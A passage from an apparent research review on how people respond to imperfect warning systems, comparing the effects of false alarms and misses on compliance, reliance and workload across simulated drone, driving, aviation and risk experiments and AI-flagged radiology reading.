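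A warning can be unwelcome even when the danger is not personal, because of the disruption it causes. A pilot who has to abandon a landing, or a plant manager who has to stop production, may want the warning to be false almost as much as a patient does. The disruption would then encourage scrutiny by making a check more valuable and the warning harder to accept. Protection took only four seconds in the armour task, so neither effect was strong, and the task is a poor guide to how people treat a warning that would close an airport.

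## How do warnings shift attention and workload between tasks?

People who use a warning system usually have other work to do, such as flying a plane or driving a car. When a danger warning interrupts that work, they have to make a decision. They can keep working after an all-clear, but only if they trust it enough to stop looking for the hazard. Otherwise they have to keep watching the evidence, which can take more time than the interruptions do.

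Suppose an operator gets ten warnings in an hour and spends 20 seconds on each, or 200 seconds in all. If the operator also spends 10% of the remaining time looking at the gauges in case the system has missed something, that takes another 340 seconds. Lowering the system's warning threshold should increase the time spent on warnings, because there will be more of them, and reduce the time spent on the gauges, because the system will miss less.

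If compliance depends only on how often warnings are right (the PPV) and reliance only on how often all-clears are right (the NPV), the two should be independent. False alarms should not change what people do while the system is silent, and misses should not change how they respond to warnings. Researchers have mostly confirmed the prediction about misses, but false alarms often affect both compliance and reliance.

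### Where drone pilots looked

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alarm when it detected a failure. False alarms were associated with worse performance at monitoring the gauges, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

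However, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), which they wrote with a third researcher, describes the same data differently. It reports that false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, but that the measures of the other tasks were not sensitive enough to establish this.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used a similar simulation and recorded where 39 student pilots looked. The pilots mainly had to fly to assigned locations and report what they saw there. Along the way, they searched a camera view for small camouflaged targets and monitored the gauges, which indicated ten failures over the session. Some failures occurred during quiet flying and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

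One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these aids gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told pilots which kind of error to expect, but not how often it would happen.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
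|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Quiet time spent looking at the camera view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time to failures while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |

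Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but this did not help them detect more failures. Their flying did not suffer, because they took the time from the search for targets, which mattered less. They found the fewest targets, although the differences in target detection were not statistically significant.

Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges about four seconds after it sounded, as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds and detected fewer than half of the failures that occurred while they were busy. During quiet flying, every group detected every failure, and all three aids made pilots faster. The false alarms therefore hurt performance mainly when pilots had something else to do.

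The delay is surprising because most of this aid's warnings were correct. If it sounded for nine of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, its PPV was 75%. In Getty and colleagues' experiment, most responses were quick at PPVs as low as 39%. The drone pilots were busier, and the researchers had told them to expect false alarms, so they may have responded slowly from the start rather than slowing down as they learned to distrust the aid.

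Wickens and colleagues also tried to separate the delay before looking from the time spent checking. Compared with the perfect aid, the false-alarm-prone aid delayed responses about seven seconds more than it delayed the first look, and they attribute this difference to pilots examining the gauges before responding. The calculation, which would be direct evidence of scrutiny, is doubtful because pilots with no aid responded after 11.5 seconds on average but first looked at the gauges after 19. That makes little sense if both averages cover the same failures.

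False alarms also seemed to affect what pilots did when the aid was silent. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid then spent twice as much time looking at the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the whole system. But their aid also missed a failure, so they had some reason to keep watching.

### False alarms without any misses

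Dixon and colleagues removed this ambiguity by testing an aid that gave many false alarms but never missed a failure. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each 30-second trial, the students got a new safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and had to press a key if the needle left it. The gauge failed in half the trials. When an aid detected a failure, a synthetic voice said "one".

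Each student completed 80 trials after practice. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%, and the miss-prone aid had the reverse. The researchers again told students which kind of error to expect. They excluded one student who used the miss-prone aid because of unusually poor tracking.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in 80 trials | None | 40 | 72 | 8 |
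| False alarms | None | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | None | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Tracking error before any failure or warning | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, failures with a warning | None | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The table swaps the tracking errors that the report's text gives for no aid and the perfect aid. They appear to be reversed in the text, which also describes the perfect aid as possibly helpful.

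Misses affected only reliance, as predicted. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked worse than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge, but they responded just as quickly when a warning sounded. They caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

False alarms affected both. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true warning as those with the perfect aid. They also tracked much worse before any warning had sounded, although they could have ignored the gauge because this aid's silence was always trustworthy. The result was the same in trials where the aid stayed silent throughout, but each student had only eight of those. Their tracking error was also higher than with the miss-prone aid, but not statistically significantly so.

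Dixon and colleagues think students responded slowly because they double-checked the gauge. If so, the checking was not very effective, because students still accepted 35% of the false alarms. They had to read an awkward gauge and compare it with a range they worked out themselves, whereas Manzey and colleagues' students could open an image that always gave the right answer.

The students may also have found it easier to catch a miss than to reject a false alarm. A missed failure stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, so they had many chances to see it. After a false alarm, they had to decide that nothing was wrong while the needle kept moving, and they could not take back a key press. The difference between 95% and 35% therefore doesn't show that they tried harder to check the gauge when there was no warning than when there was one.

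### Workload that response times miss

These results show where attention went, but not how hard people felt they were working. Neither Wickens and colleagues nor Dixon and colleagues report asking participants to rate their workload. In the drone study, "high workload" means that a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target, which describes the task rather than the pilot's effort. Tracking error is only indirect evidence of effort, since it can also rise because someone is looking elsewhere.

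Response times can be even more misleading. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to warnings in 0.37 seconds, which makes the task look easy, but their tracking had already worsened because they were monitoring the gauge during silence. A model like Purdue's, which infers a hidden workload state from response times, would not detect this decline in tracking if the all-clear was silent.

False alarms can lead to the opposite mistake. If researchers had recorded only the drone pilots' response times, they might have interpreted the 16-second delay before the pilots first looked at the gauges as hard thinking about the warning.

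### Why would false alarms make people distrust silence?

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the warnings interrupted the students, since sudden sounds pull attention away from other tasks. The false-alarm-prone aid gave a spoken warning in 72 of the 80 trials, nine times as often as the miss-prone aid. But the researchers measured tracking before the warning in each trial, so an interruption could have affected it only if the effects lasted into the next trial or students were bracing for the next warning.

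Students may instead have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the warning. This would have been sensible, because a warning came in nine trials out of ten. The safe range changed in every trial, so working out the limits in advance would have let students judge the warning faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because students with this aid responded slowly, but the students might have been even slower without preparing. If they were preparing, the poor tracking does not show that they distrusted the aid's silence.

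The remaining explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A person who checks a false alarm finds the error immediately, but may discover a miss much later or never. False alarms could therefore damage trust in the whole system, including its all-clears. Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing on Operator Use of an Automated Aid*, also proposed that the difference might arise because false alarms are more salient.

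Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* by making both kinds of error equally visible. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurry pictures, with a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue before every picture in the aided blocks. After each picture, the students learned whether they had been right. They had no second task to interrupt and no silent period in which to prepare.

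The researchers varied the accuracy of one cue while holding the other at 90%. They measured compliance and reliance against each student's unaided decisions, as Wiczorek and Meyer did with faulty products:

| What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPV: 75% or 95% | PPV: 90% | No significant difference in compliance |
| PPV: 75% or 95% | NPV: 90% | Reliance only at the higher PPV |

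When the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students made no measurable use of the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time. They had nothing to gain by ignoring it, since they lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. With the more accurate aids, they would have done better by following every cue.

Wiczorek and colleagues reject the simple version of the salience explanation because the errors were equally visible. They leave open a subtler version, in which people pay more attention to cues that indicate a threat and so remember those cues' errors more vividly. They also suggest that the cause may be fear of misses. This fear would make people stop relying on all-clears sooner than on warnings after any loss of trust, whichever type of error caused it.

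Fear of misses fits the full pattern better than a general loss of trust does. A general loss of trust should have made people doubt the system's warnings too, but misses didn't have that effect in this experiment or in Dixon and colleagues'. Gérard and Manzey (2010), cited by Wiczorek and colleagues, likewise found that a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while it took a larger fall in PPV to reduce compliance.

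Students' reported confidence also counts against a general loss of trust. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), a journal article that seems to describe the same experiment, adds response times and subjective confidence to the analysis. Response times followed the same pattern as the decisions. Reliance depended on the PPV, but the NPV did not affect compliance. However, the PPV did not significantly affect students' subjective estimates for all-clears. Students seem to have acted as if false alarms had made the all-clear less trustworthy, without reporting less confidence in it.

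The evidence for the asymmetry is still limited. Each group in the digit task had only 15 students, so a modest effect of misses on compliance could have gone undetected. Finding a significant effect on reliance but not on compliance does not prove that the two effects differ. The worse tracking in Dixon and colleagues' experiment may have had more than one cause, and the digit task cannot show whether interruptions or preparation contributed to it.

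### When more false alarms free attention

In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, lowering the alert's threshold led to more false alarms and fewer misses, and it improved pilots' performance on their other task, tracking. Average tracking error was 245 with the lower threshold and 274 with the neutral one. Pilots also became much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens and Colcombe think that pilots spent less time checking the traffic display while the alert was silent because it missed fewer conflicts.

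Wickens and Colcombe's result may differ from Dixon and colleagues' because the number of alerts and the PPV changed much less. Lowering the threshold of the simple on-off alert raised the number of alerts from 46 to 58 and reduced the PPV only from 78% to 72%. Dixon and colleagues compared aids that gave eight and 72 warnings, with PPVs of 100% and 56%. A few extra interruptions can be worthwhile if people can rely more on the absence of an alert, but dozens probably are not. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to much lower thresholds.

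Whether alerts are spoken or visual may also matter. The lower threshold helped tracking less when alerts were spoken than when the border of the display changed colour. With that threshold, tracking was slightly worse with spoken alerts than with visual ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. It is harder to delay responding to a voice than to a coloured border, so each additional false alarm probably disrupts tracking more when it is spoken.

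But even this research group's results are mixed. In Colcombe's doctoral dissertation, which examined the same features of alerts, aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. The two cockpit experiments also used different pilots, with only 12 in each, so some of the improvement could be due to differences between the two groups.

### Drivers who ignored the beeps

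People can also keep an unreliable warning from hurting their performance by ignoring it. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, studied this with dashcam videos of real near-collisions. In the first experiment, 46 young drivers watched clips of one to five seconds and indicated whether the hazard was on the left or the right. Three short beeps sounded half or a quarter of a second before the hazard began, as it began, or a tenth of a second after. A fifth of the clips with this warning system had no beeps.

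The beeps helped at every timing, even when they came late. The earliest ones sped up responses by about 0.4 seconds compared with no warning, but reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. Missing warnings did no measurable harm. When a clip had no beep, drivers responded about as fast as they did in a separate block without warnings. But every clip contained a hazard, so a beep was never a false alarm.

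In the second experiment, half of the clips contained no hazard, and 48 new drivers first had to decide whether there was one. The presence or absence of beeps was correct in 80% of clips for one group, so the PPV and NPV were both 80%, and in 50% for the other, which is no better than chance. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 19 to 1 for accuracy and 12 to 1 for response time.

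Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate badly timed and missing warnings but ignore warnings once false alarms are included. Dixon and colleagues' students apparently slowed down to test each warning, but drivers with the 80% system did not. These drivers did not ignore the sound completely, though, because in clips with no hazard they were faster to report that the road was safe if they had heard a beep. Song and Wolfe suggest that the sound made them more alert.

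False alarms may be only part of the reason the beeps stopped helping. The second experiment also made hazards less common and changed the drivers' task. In the first experiment, drivers knew that a hazard was coming, so a beep signaled when to respond. In the second, they had to watch for evidence that there was a hazard at all. They were right about 93% of the time, so a beep that was right 80% of the time could add little.

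These drivers also had no other task, and a warning is most useful to someone whose attention is elsewhere. Song and Wolfe acknowledge that distracted drivers might have benefited from the same beeps. Their second experiment also included at least 20 false alarms in a session, while the simulator studies that found benefits from imperfect warnings had eight or fewer. Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may start ignoring the warnings after a certain number of false alarms.

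Ignoring a warning system can even protect people from its misses. Song and Wolfe cite a driving simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2019), *The Car That Cried Wolf*, which compared an oversensitive collision system with one that had always been right. When the system failed to warn of a critical situation, drivers who had learned to ignore the oversensitive one were less affected.

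## Does a riskier situation make people depend on alerts more or less?

When more is at stake, people might depend more on a warning system because they want more help, or less because a mistake would have worse consequences. Researchers have tested this by changing what people stand to lose while keeping the system the same. In several experiments, people with more to lose checked automated advice more often or took over some of the system's work. But the effects are modest, and a close follow-up to one of these experiments found no effect. When people had to choose between a human adviser and a machine, higher risk sometimes made them more likely to choose the machine.

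### What should higher stakes change?

The answer depends on which losses grow. If the Purdue engineers had doubled only the time lost to an injury in the armour task, the break-even probability would have fallen from 20% to 10%, and people should have put on heavy armour at weaker signs of danger, complying with more warnings and relying on fewer all-clears. Dependence combines compliance and reliance, so it could rise, fall or stay the same even though both changed.

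If the engineers had also doubled the time lost to wearing heavy armour, break-even would have stayed at 20%, and people would have had no new reason to favour either message, but they would have had more reason to check. A perfect check would have saved an average of 5.6 seconds instead of 2.8 after "safe", and 2.4 seconds instead of 1.2 after "danger". A four-second check would therefore have become worthwhile after "safe".

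Many experimenters raise the stakes in roughly this second way, by penalizing poor performance of any kind more heavily. Their experiments should therefore mainly produce more checking. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), on diagnosis with an AI system's help, gives a psychological reason to expect the same. People with more to lose should be more motivated to think, which should make them slower, less trusting and less likely to accept wrong advice.

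### A virtual fall

Researchers can't put people in real danger to see whether they check a machine's advice, but they can use virtual reality to make people feel at risk. In one experiment, 65 people on a virtual planet had to walk from a small capsule along a ramp to reset equipment. The ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, depending on the trial. Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp unless the participant first applied the right protective alloy. If they got it wrong, the ramp cracked, and anyone who did not step back quickly fell for a second and a half.

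Thirty-four participants had an automated aid that identified the exact condition and the alloy to use. The other 31 had a simpler aid that showed only whether there was a problem and its general type, so they still had to look at the readings themselves. Both aids were always right, but the researchers did not reveal this and told everyone to verify the diagnosis for their own safety.

Being at 70 metres felt riskier to people, and height accounted for 51% of the variation in one set of risk ratings, after setting aside variation due to other factors. Height had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the aid, but at 70 metres those with the more complete aid looked at more of the readings and took longer to decide. By the same measure, height accounted for 10% of the variation in checking and 6% of the variation in decision time. People with the simpler aid hardly changed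 their behaviour, since they had to look at the readings anyway.

With the more complete aid, a whole trial took an average of 42.6 seconds at a height of 70 metres and 38.7 seconds near the ground. Some of that difference may be due to cautious walking. People also had to respond when a voice called their number, and height did not significantly affect how well they did this. But they got about 97% of these responses right, so the task was probably too easy to show a moderate rise in workload.

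People checked the aid less as it kept being right, but this decline was much smaller at a height of 70 metres. Some complacency remained even there, as people with the more complete aid checked less than those with the simpler one. The researchers excluded three people who never checked anything, so the averages somewhat understate people's complacency.

This experiment cannot show whether people checked warnings or all-clears more. Participants needed two readings to confirm that something was wrong, but all four to confirm that nothing was wrong. The researchers measured checking as a share of the readings needed and combined the two kinds of trial.

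### Money at stake

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied risk with financial incentives instead of height. Participants chose which unmanned vehicle to send on each mission, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. They could verify the advice with a calculator, but were penalized for doing so.

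On high-risk missions, people verified the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. They also took longer, except when the aid was more transparent about its reasoning. Transparency also reduced verification, without making decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues argue that the extra work on high-risk missions is not necessarily a problem, because people caught more of the aid's mistakes. The increase in verification suggests that participants were examining the advice, not just rejecting more of it, which would also have caught more mistakes.

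Some of the same researchers later found no such effect (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*). They gave 73 students a similar task with the same kind of bonus scheme. Each mission had a blue "Low" or red "High" risk label, and the aid was right 80% of the time. Risk did not affect how often students rejected wrong advice or how long they took to decide. When given the choice, they asked to see more of the aid's reasoning on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .10).

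The students asked for this information more often on missions they had rated as difficult, so they had some interest in it. They may just not have cared much about the money, since the bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, or about 20 cents a mission. They also had at most 24 seconds to decide, which left little time to slow down. But the time limit does not explain why they seldom asked for extra information that was free and appeared immediately.

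In an experiment for the US Air Force, Shaw (2022, *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*) gave 30 participants $50 each, of which they would lose either $10 or $40 if they scored below a set level. Participants used four simulated drones to keep enemies out of a no-fly zone, while an autonomous partner guarded a neighbouring area with four more. They could also intervene in the partner's area. Those who stood to lose $40 intervened more and let fewer enemies through, but did not score significantly higher.

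The scoring may explain this. For each of the more valuable enemies in the partner's area, a participant gained 50 points if the partner destroyed it, gained 30 for destroying it personally, and lost 30 if it reached the no-fly zone. If the partner had probability q of stopping it, leaving it alone was worth 50q − 30(1 − q) points on average, which is more than 30 when q is above 75%. The threshold is the same for the less valuable enemies. Intervening therefore raised the expected score only when the partner had more than a 25% chance of missing the enemy, and it also took time away from the participant's own area.

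The size of the possible loss did not change this calculation. Shaw concludes that people in risky situations may use automation too little and give themselves unnecessary work. But each group had only about 15 people, so a modest improvement in scores could have gone undetected.

Stakes can also affect how people feel about advice without changing what they do with it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) examines whether people withhold judgment when an AI system offers an answer. Higher stakes did not significantly change the effect of AI advice on withholding judgment (p = .312), but the effect of advice on confidence was 10.5 points lower with stakes than without (p = .006). Stakes raised accuracy by about six percentage points without AI advice and seven with it, so people seem to have tried harder in both cases.

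### When trust affects behaviour

Height made people check the aid more without changing how much they said they trusted it. One explanation is that trust guides what people do only under certain conditions. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the person must face a noticeable choice about whether to depend on the system and must have something to lose.

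The researchers tested this with 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a separate signalling system. The system was 90% reliable in one condition and 60% in another, and each person had a version prone either to false alarms or to misses. The researchers told half of the participants that they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they did badly.

The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. This is a cleaner separation than Dixon and colleagues found, since in their experiment false alarms affected both. Chancey and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each effect passed through trust. In its simplest form, the method divides an effect like this:

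total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here, a is how much false alarms change trust, and b is how much compliance changes with trust when the false-alarm rate stays the same. Suppose false alarms lower trust by two points, and each one-point drop in trust goes with a drop of five percentage points in compliance. If compliance falls by 15 percentage points in all, the drop in trust accounts for ten of them, and the other five have some other cause.

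Trust partly explained the effect of false alarms on compliance. For the effect of misses on reliance, a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence that an effect is absent, favoured no role for trust. This fits the idea that trust matters when people notice they have a choice. A warning makes people decide whether to believe it, but silence does not, so someone who starts watching the gauges after a few misses may never consider whether they trust the system. Chancey and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two separate kinds of trust, one in warnings and one in silence.

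The participants had rated their trust in how well the system performed, how it worked, and what it was for. Individual aspects of trust explained the effects of false alarms only in the high-risk group, where false alarms affected compliance through trust in the system's purpose and reliance through trust in how it worked. In both cases, according to Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), false alarms first changed people's view of how well the system performed, and that view shaped their trust in its purpose and in how it worked.

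False alarms affected reliance through trust but had no detectable effect on reliance overall. Something else may have offset the effect through trust, or the overall effect may have been too small to detect. The effect through trust may be a weak form of the spillover from false alarms to all-clears that other researchers have observed.

On this account, risk makes people act on their opinion of the system. Someone who thinks poorly of an alarm but has nothing to lose may obey it anyway, because obeying it takes no more effort than ignoring it. When something is at stake, that poor opinion gives them a reason to hesitate. This does not mean that the high-risk group's overall dependence on the system was higher or lower.

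The evidence for this account has some gaps. Each combination of risk and error type included only about 22 people, so the apparent difference between the high-risk and low-risk groups could be due to chance. The researchers also controlled the false alarms but only measured trust, so people who had complied with many warnings may have rated the system higher to match their behavior.

A US Army experiment that added no risk is at least consistent with the theory. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators do four simulated flying tasks at once, in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance slipped. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this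 system predicted how much they used it. Raising its reliability from 70% to 90% made no detectable difference to how much they used it.

Workload did predict whether the aviators accepted a prompt. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they didn't. Busy aviators may have needed the help more, or had less attention for deciding whether to accept it. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept watching it. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of trust, and the aviators rated their trust only after each trial.

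Even real risk may not make people act on their trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of experiments with AI advisers, concludes that when people report less trust, they do not consistently use the advice less.

### Two advisers who disagree

Most warning systems are the only source of advice, so a person who depends on them less has to do more of the work, but someone with two conflicting advisers can rely less on one by following the other. In Lyons and Stokes (2012), *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, 40 people chose routes for a military convoy. An automated map showed the danger on each route, and a human aid recommended a route. At the highest of three levels of risk, people followed the human less, which suggests they relied more on the map. They reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on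 each.

In the high-risk scenario, people may have rejected the human's advice because the only evidence they could see was against it. The human gave no reasons, and in that scenario always recommended a route that conflicted with the map's record of past attacks. The result might still show that people turn to machines in dangerous situations, but the design does not rule out this simpler explanation.

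*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports a different result from the same kind of task. Its 126 students saw a map showing the sites of past bombings and areas of insurgent activity, and a 30-second video in which an intelligence officer recommended a different route. Each student made one choice, then rated both sources, the workload and the risk. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived risk, but did not trust the map more. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, by 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation of workload.

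These are correlations, because every student faced the same situation. Perceived risk may have increased trust in the officer, but students who already believed the officer would also have had reason to think the map's route was dangerous. Pearson and colleagues also measured trust, whereas Lyons and Stokes found their effect in the routes people chose, not in their stated intentions, so the two results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

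Experience may matter more than either. *Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces on this task. The soldiers were more likely to choose the route that neither source had recommended (p = .011). They also reportedly perceived less risk, rating it 3.14 on average, against 4.52 for the students. But Pearson and colleagues report the same average and standard deviation for their students' general trust in other people, and an average of 3.08 for perceived risk. If the trust and risk figures were mixed up, the soldiers and students may have seen the situation as about equally risky.

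### Why the results conflict

The experimenters created risk in very different ways:

| Study | What people stood to lose | What higher risk did |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-height experiment | A simulated fall of 70 metres instead of half a metre | More checking, slower decisions, no change in trust |
| Loft and colleagues | More money on some decisions | More checking, fewer wrong recommendations accepted, higher workload |
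| Tatasciore and colleagues | More of a small bonus on some missions | No detectable effect |
| Shaw | $40 instead of $10 | More interventions, no significant gain in score |
| Chancey and colleagues | Extra unpaid time | Trust carried some effects of false alarms |
| Lyons and Stokes | A fictional convoy on more dangerous routes | Less reliance on the human adviser |

Experiments can raise the stakes with real but mild penalties in money or time, or with stories about disasters in which participants know that nobody will be hurt. The stories do have some effect. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people followed an automated route planner less when the story included more serious driving hazards, and Wiczorek and Meyer's cancer-screening story led students to recheck more. But similar threats can produce different results. Sato and colleagues (2020) told people that they would have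 to repeat the experiment if they did badly. This had no overall effect on their trust, performance or attention, although those facing the threat reported slightly more trust in the automation when their workload was high.

Making a situation riskier can also make the task harder, as with the construction zones in Jeevanandam and Jain's driving simulator. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, gives a nearby cyclist and a swerving vehicle as examples of high-risk situations, and these can also make driving harder. The virtual ramp largely avoids this problem because the diagnosis was equally difficult at both heights.

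None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when danger becomes routine. In virtual reality, participants' ratings of the risk fell between the first and last blocks of trials, mostly at 70 metres. A pilot or plant operator who has faced the same danger for years may feel much less at risk than someone standing on a high ramp for the first time, and so may check the system less.

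## Does the pattern appear with AI flags in hospitals, courts and target identification?

Radiologists spend longer on images that an AI system has flagged as suspicious than on images it has cleared. This looks like the reverse of the armour task, but suspicious images take longer to read anyway, and software or hospital rules often require a second look at them. In a simulated drone task, people were also warier of the danger warning than of the all-clear, probably because obeying a false warning meant killing civilians.

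The costs of a mistake differ greatly between these fields:

| Field | Danger warning | All-clear | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | AI marks the images as suspicious | AI tags them as normal, or marks nothing | Anxiety, more tests, perhaps a biopsy | Doctors find a cancer later |
| Bail | Advice to detain | Advice to release | A harmless defendant goes to jail | A released defendant commits a crime or fails to appear |
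| Mine detection | A box around a shape on a sonar image | No box | Time spent on a harmless object | A ship may hit a mine |
| Drone strikes | "Enemy" | "Civilian" | Civilians die | An enemy survives to attack |

In each field, a person makes the final decision and can be blamed for it, but not every mistake comes to light. In breast screening, further tests usually reveal a false alarm within weeks, while a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. In bail decisions, a crime by a released defendant is easy to trace to the judge, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who fears blame therefore has more reason to worry about wrongly releasing someone than about wrongly jailing them.

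Rules can also determine how much people check a message. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) give two examples in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*. Airline pilots must treat every message from their collision avoidance system as genuine and respond at once, so they may not check a danger warning first. In a breast screening study, radiologists who had decided to call a woman back for tests were not supposed to change their minds after seeing what the computer had marked, which kept them from relying on an all-clear. London Fire Brigade, unlike the airlines, requires a check on many danger warnings, because it demands a phone call before it attends many automatic alarms. Since people in these cases are following rules, their responses don't show how risky a message feels to them.

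### Reading times for flagged and cleared images

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists in Germany as they read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each woman's images separately, and each could choose for each examination whether to use software with AI support. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before opening the images. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious 1.5% unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the location of the suspicious area and a prompt to reconsider.

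Median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no AI message, and 99 seconds for the most suspicious group. Part of this difference comes from the procedure, because the time for an examination with an alert includes both an ordinary reading and the review that the alert requires. Every alert also contradicts a decision the radiologist has just made, whereas the normal tag appears before they have formed an opinion.

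The 16 seconds are also hard to interpret. The AI software could list normal-tagged examinations separately for faster reading, and some radiologists used it mainly to get through those. Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings done without AI, so they could not tell whether the tag made radiologists faster or the images were just easier to read.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) had a better comparison. Eleven radiologists at a South Korean hospital read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. The AI analysed all the images, but for two of those months the radiologists could not see its results.

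| Average reading time | AI result hidden | AI result shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI found nothing | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| AI found an abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

Even when the AI's results were hidden, radiologists spent about five seconds longer on images it classified as abnormal than on those it classified as normal. When the results were shown, the difference grew to about eight seconds, so roughly two-thirds of it was unrelated to seeing them. Almost all of the rest came from radiologists speeding up after an all-clear, since a warning did not measurably slow them down.

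These figures have some weaknesses. Shin and colleagues excluded readings longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, which may have included the most thorough checks. The times also include recording the findings, which takes longer when there is something to describe. In the months with AI, 37% of the images were abnormal, compared with 45% in the other months, perhaps because radiologists used the AI's scores to pick out easy cases.

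Other studies disagree about whether an all-clear saves time. Shin and colleagues cite Pacilè and colleagues, who found that radiologists read mammograms faster when the AI's score was low and more slowly when it was high. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports that AI support in Singapore saved 18.0 seconds on images without cancer and 11.1 seconds on images with it, though the paper groups the images by true diagnosis, not by the AI's message. But Kim and colleagues, also cited by Shin and colleagues, found that in people having routine health checks, AI support lengthened the reading of normal chest X-rays and shortened that of abnormal ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the patients or the software version.

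### What the checks found

The German study also shows what radiologists gained by checking each message:

| | Tagged normal | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Radiologists' response | 8,032 went to a consensus meeting | 1,077 alerts accepted, 1,156 rejected |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 1% | 38% |

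Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts but sent only 5% of the examinations tagged normal to a consensus meeting. Some of those referrals did not involve overruling the AI, because in many cases only one of the two radiologists was using the AI software, and the other could have asked for the meeting without seeing the tag.

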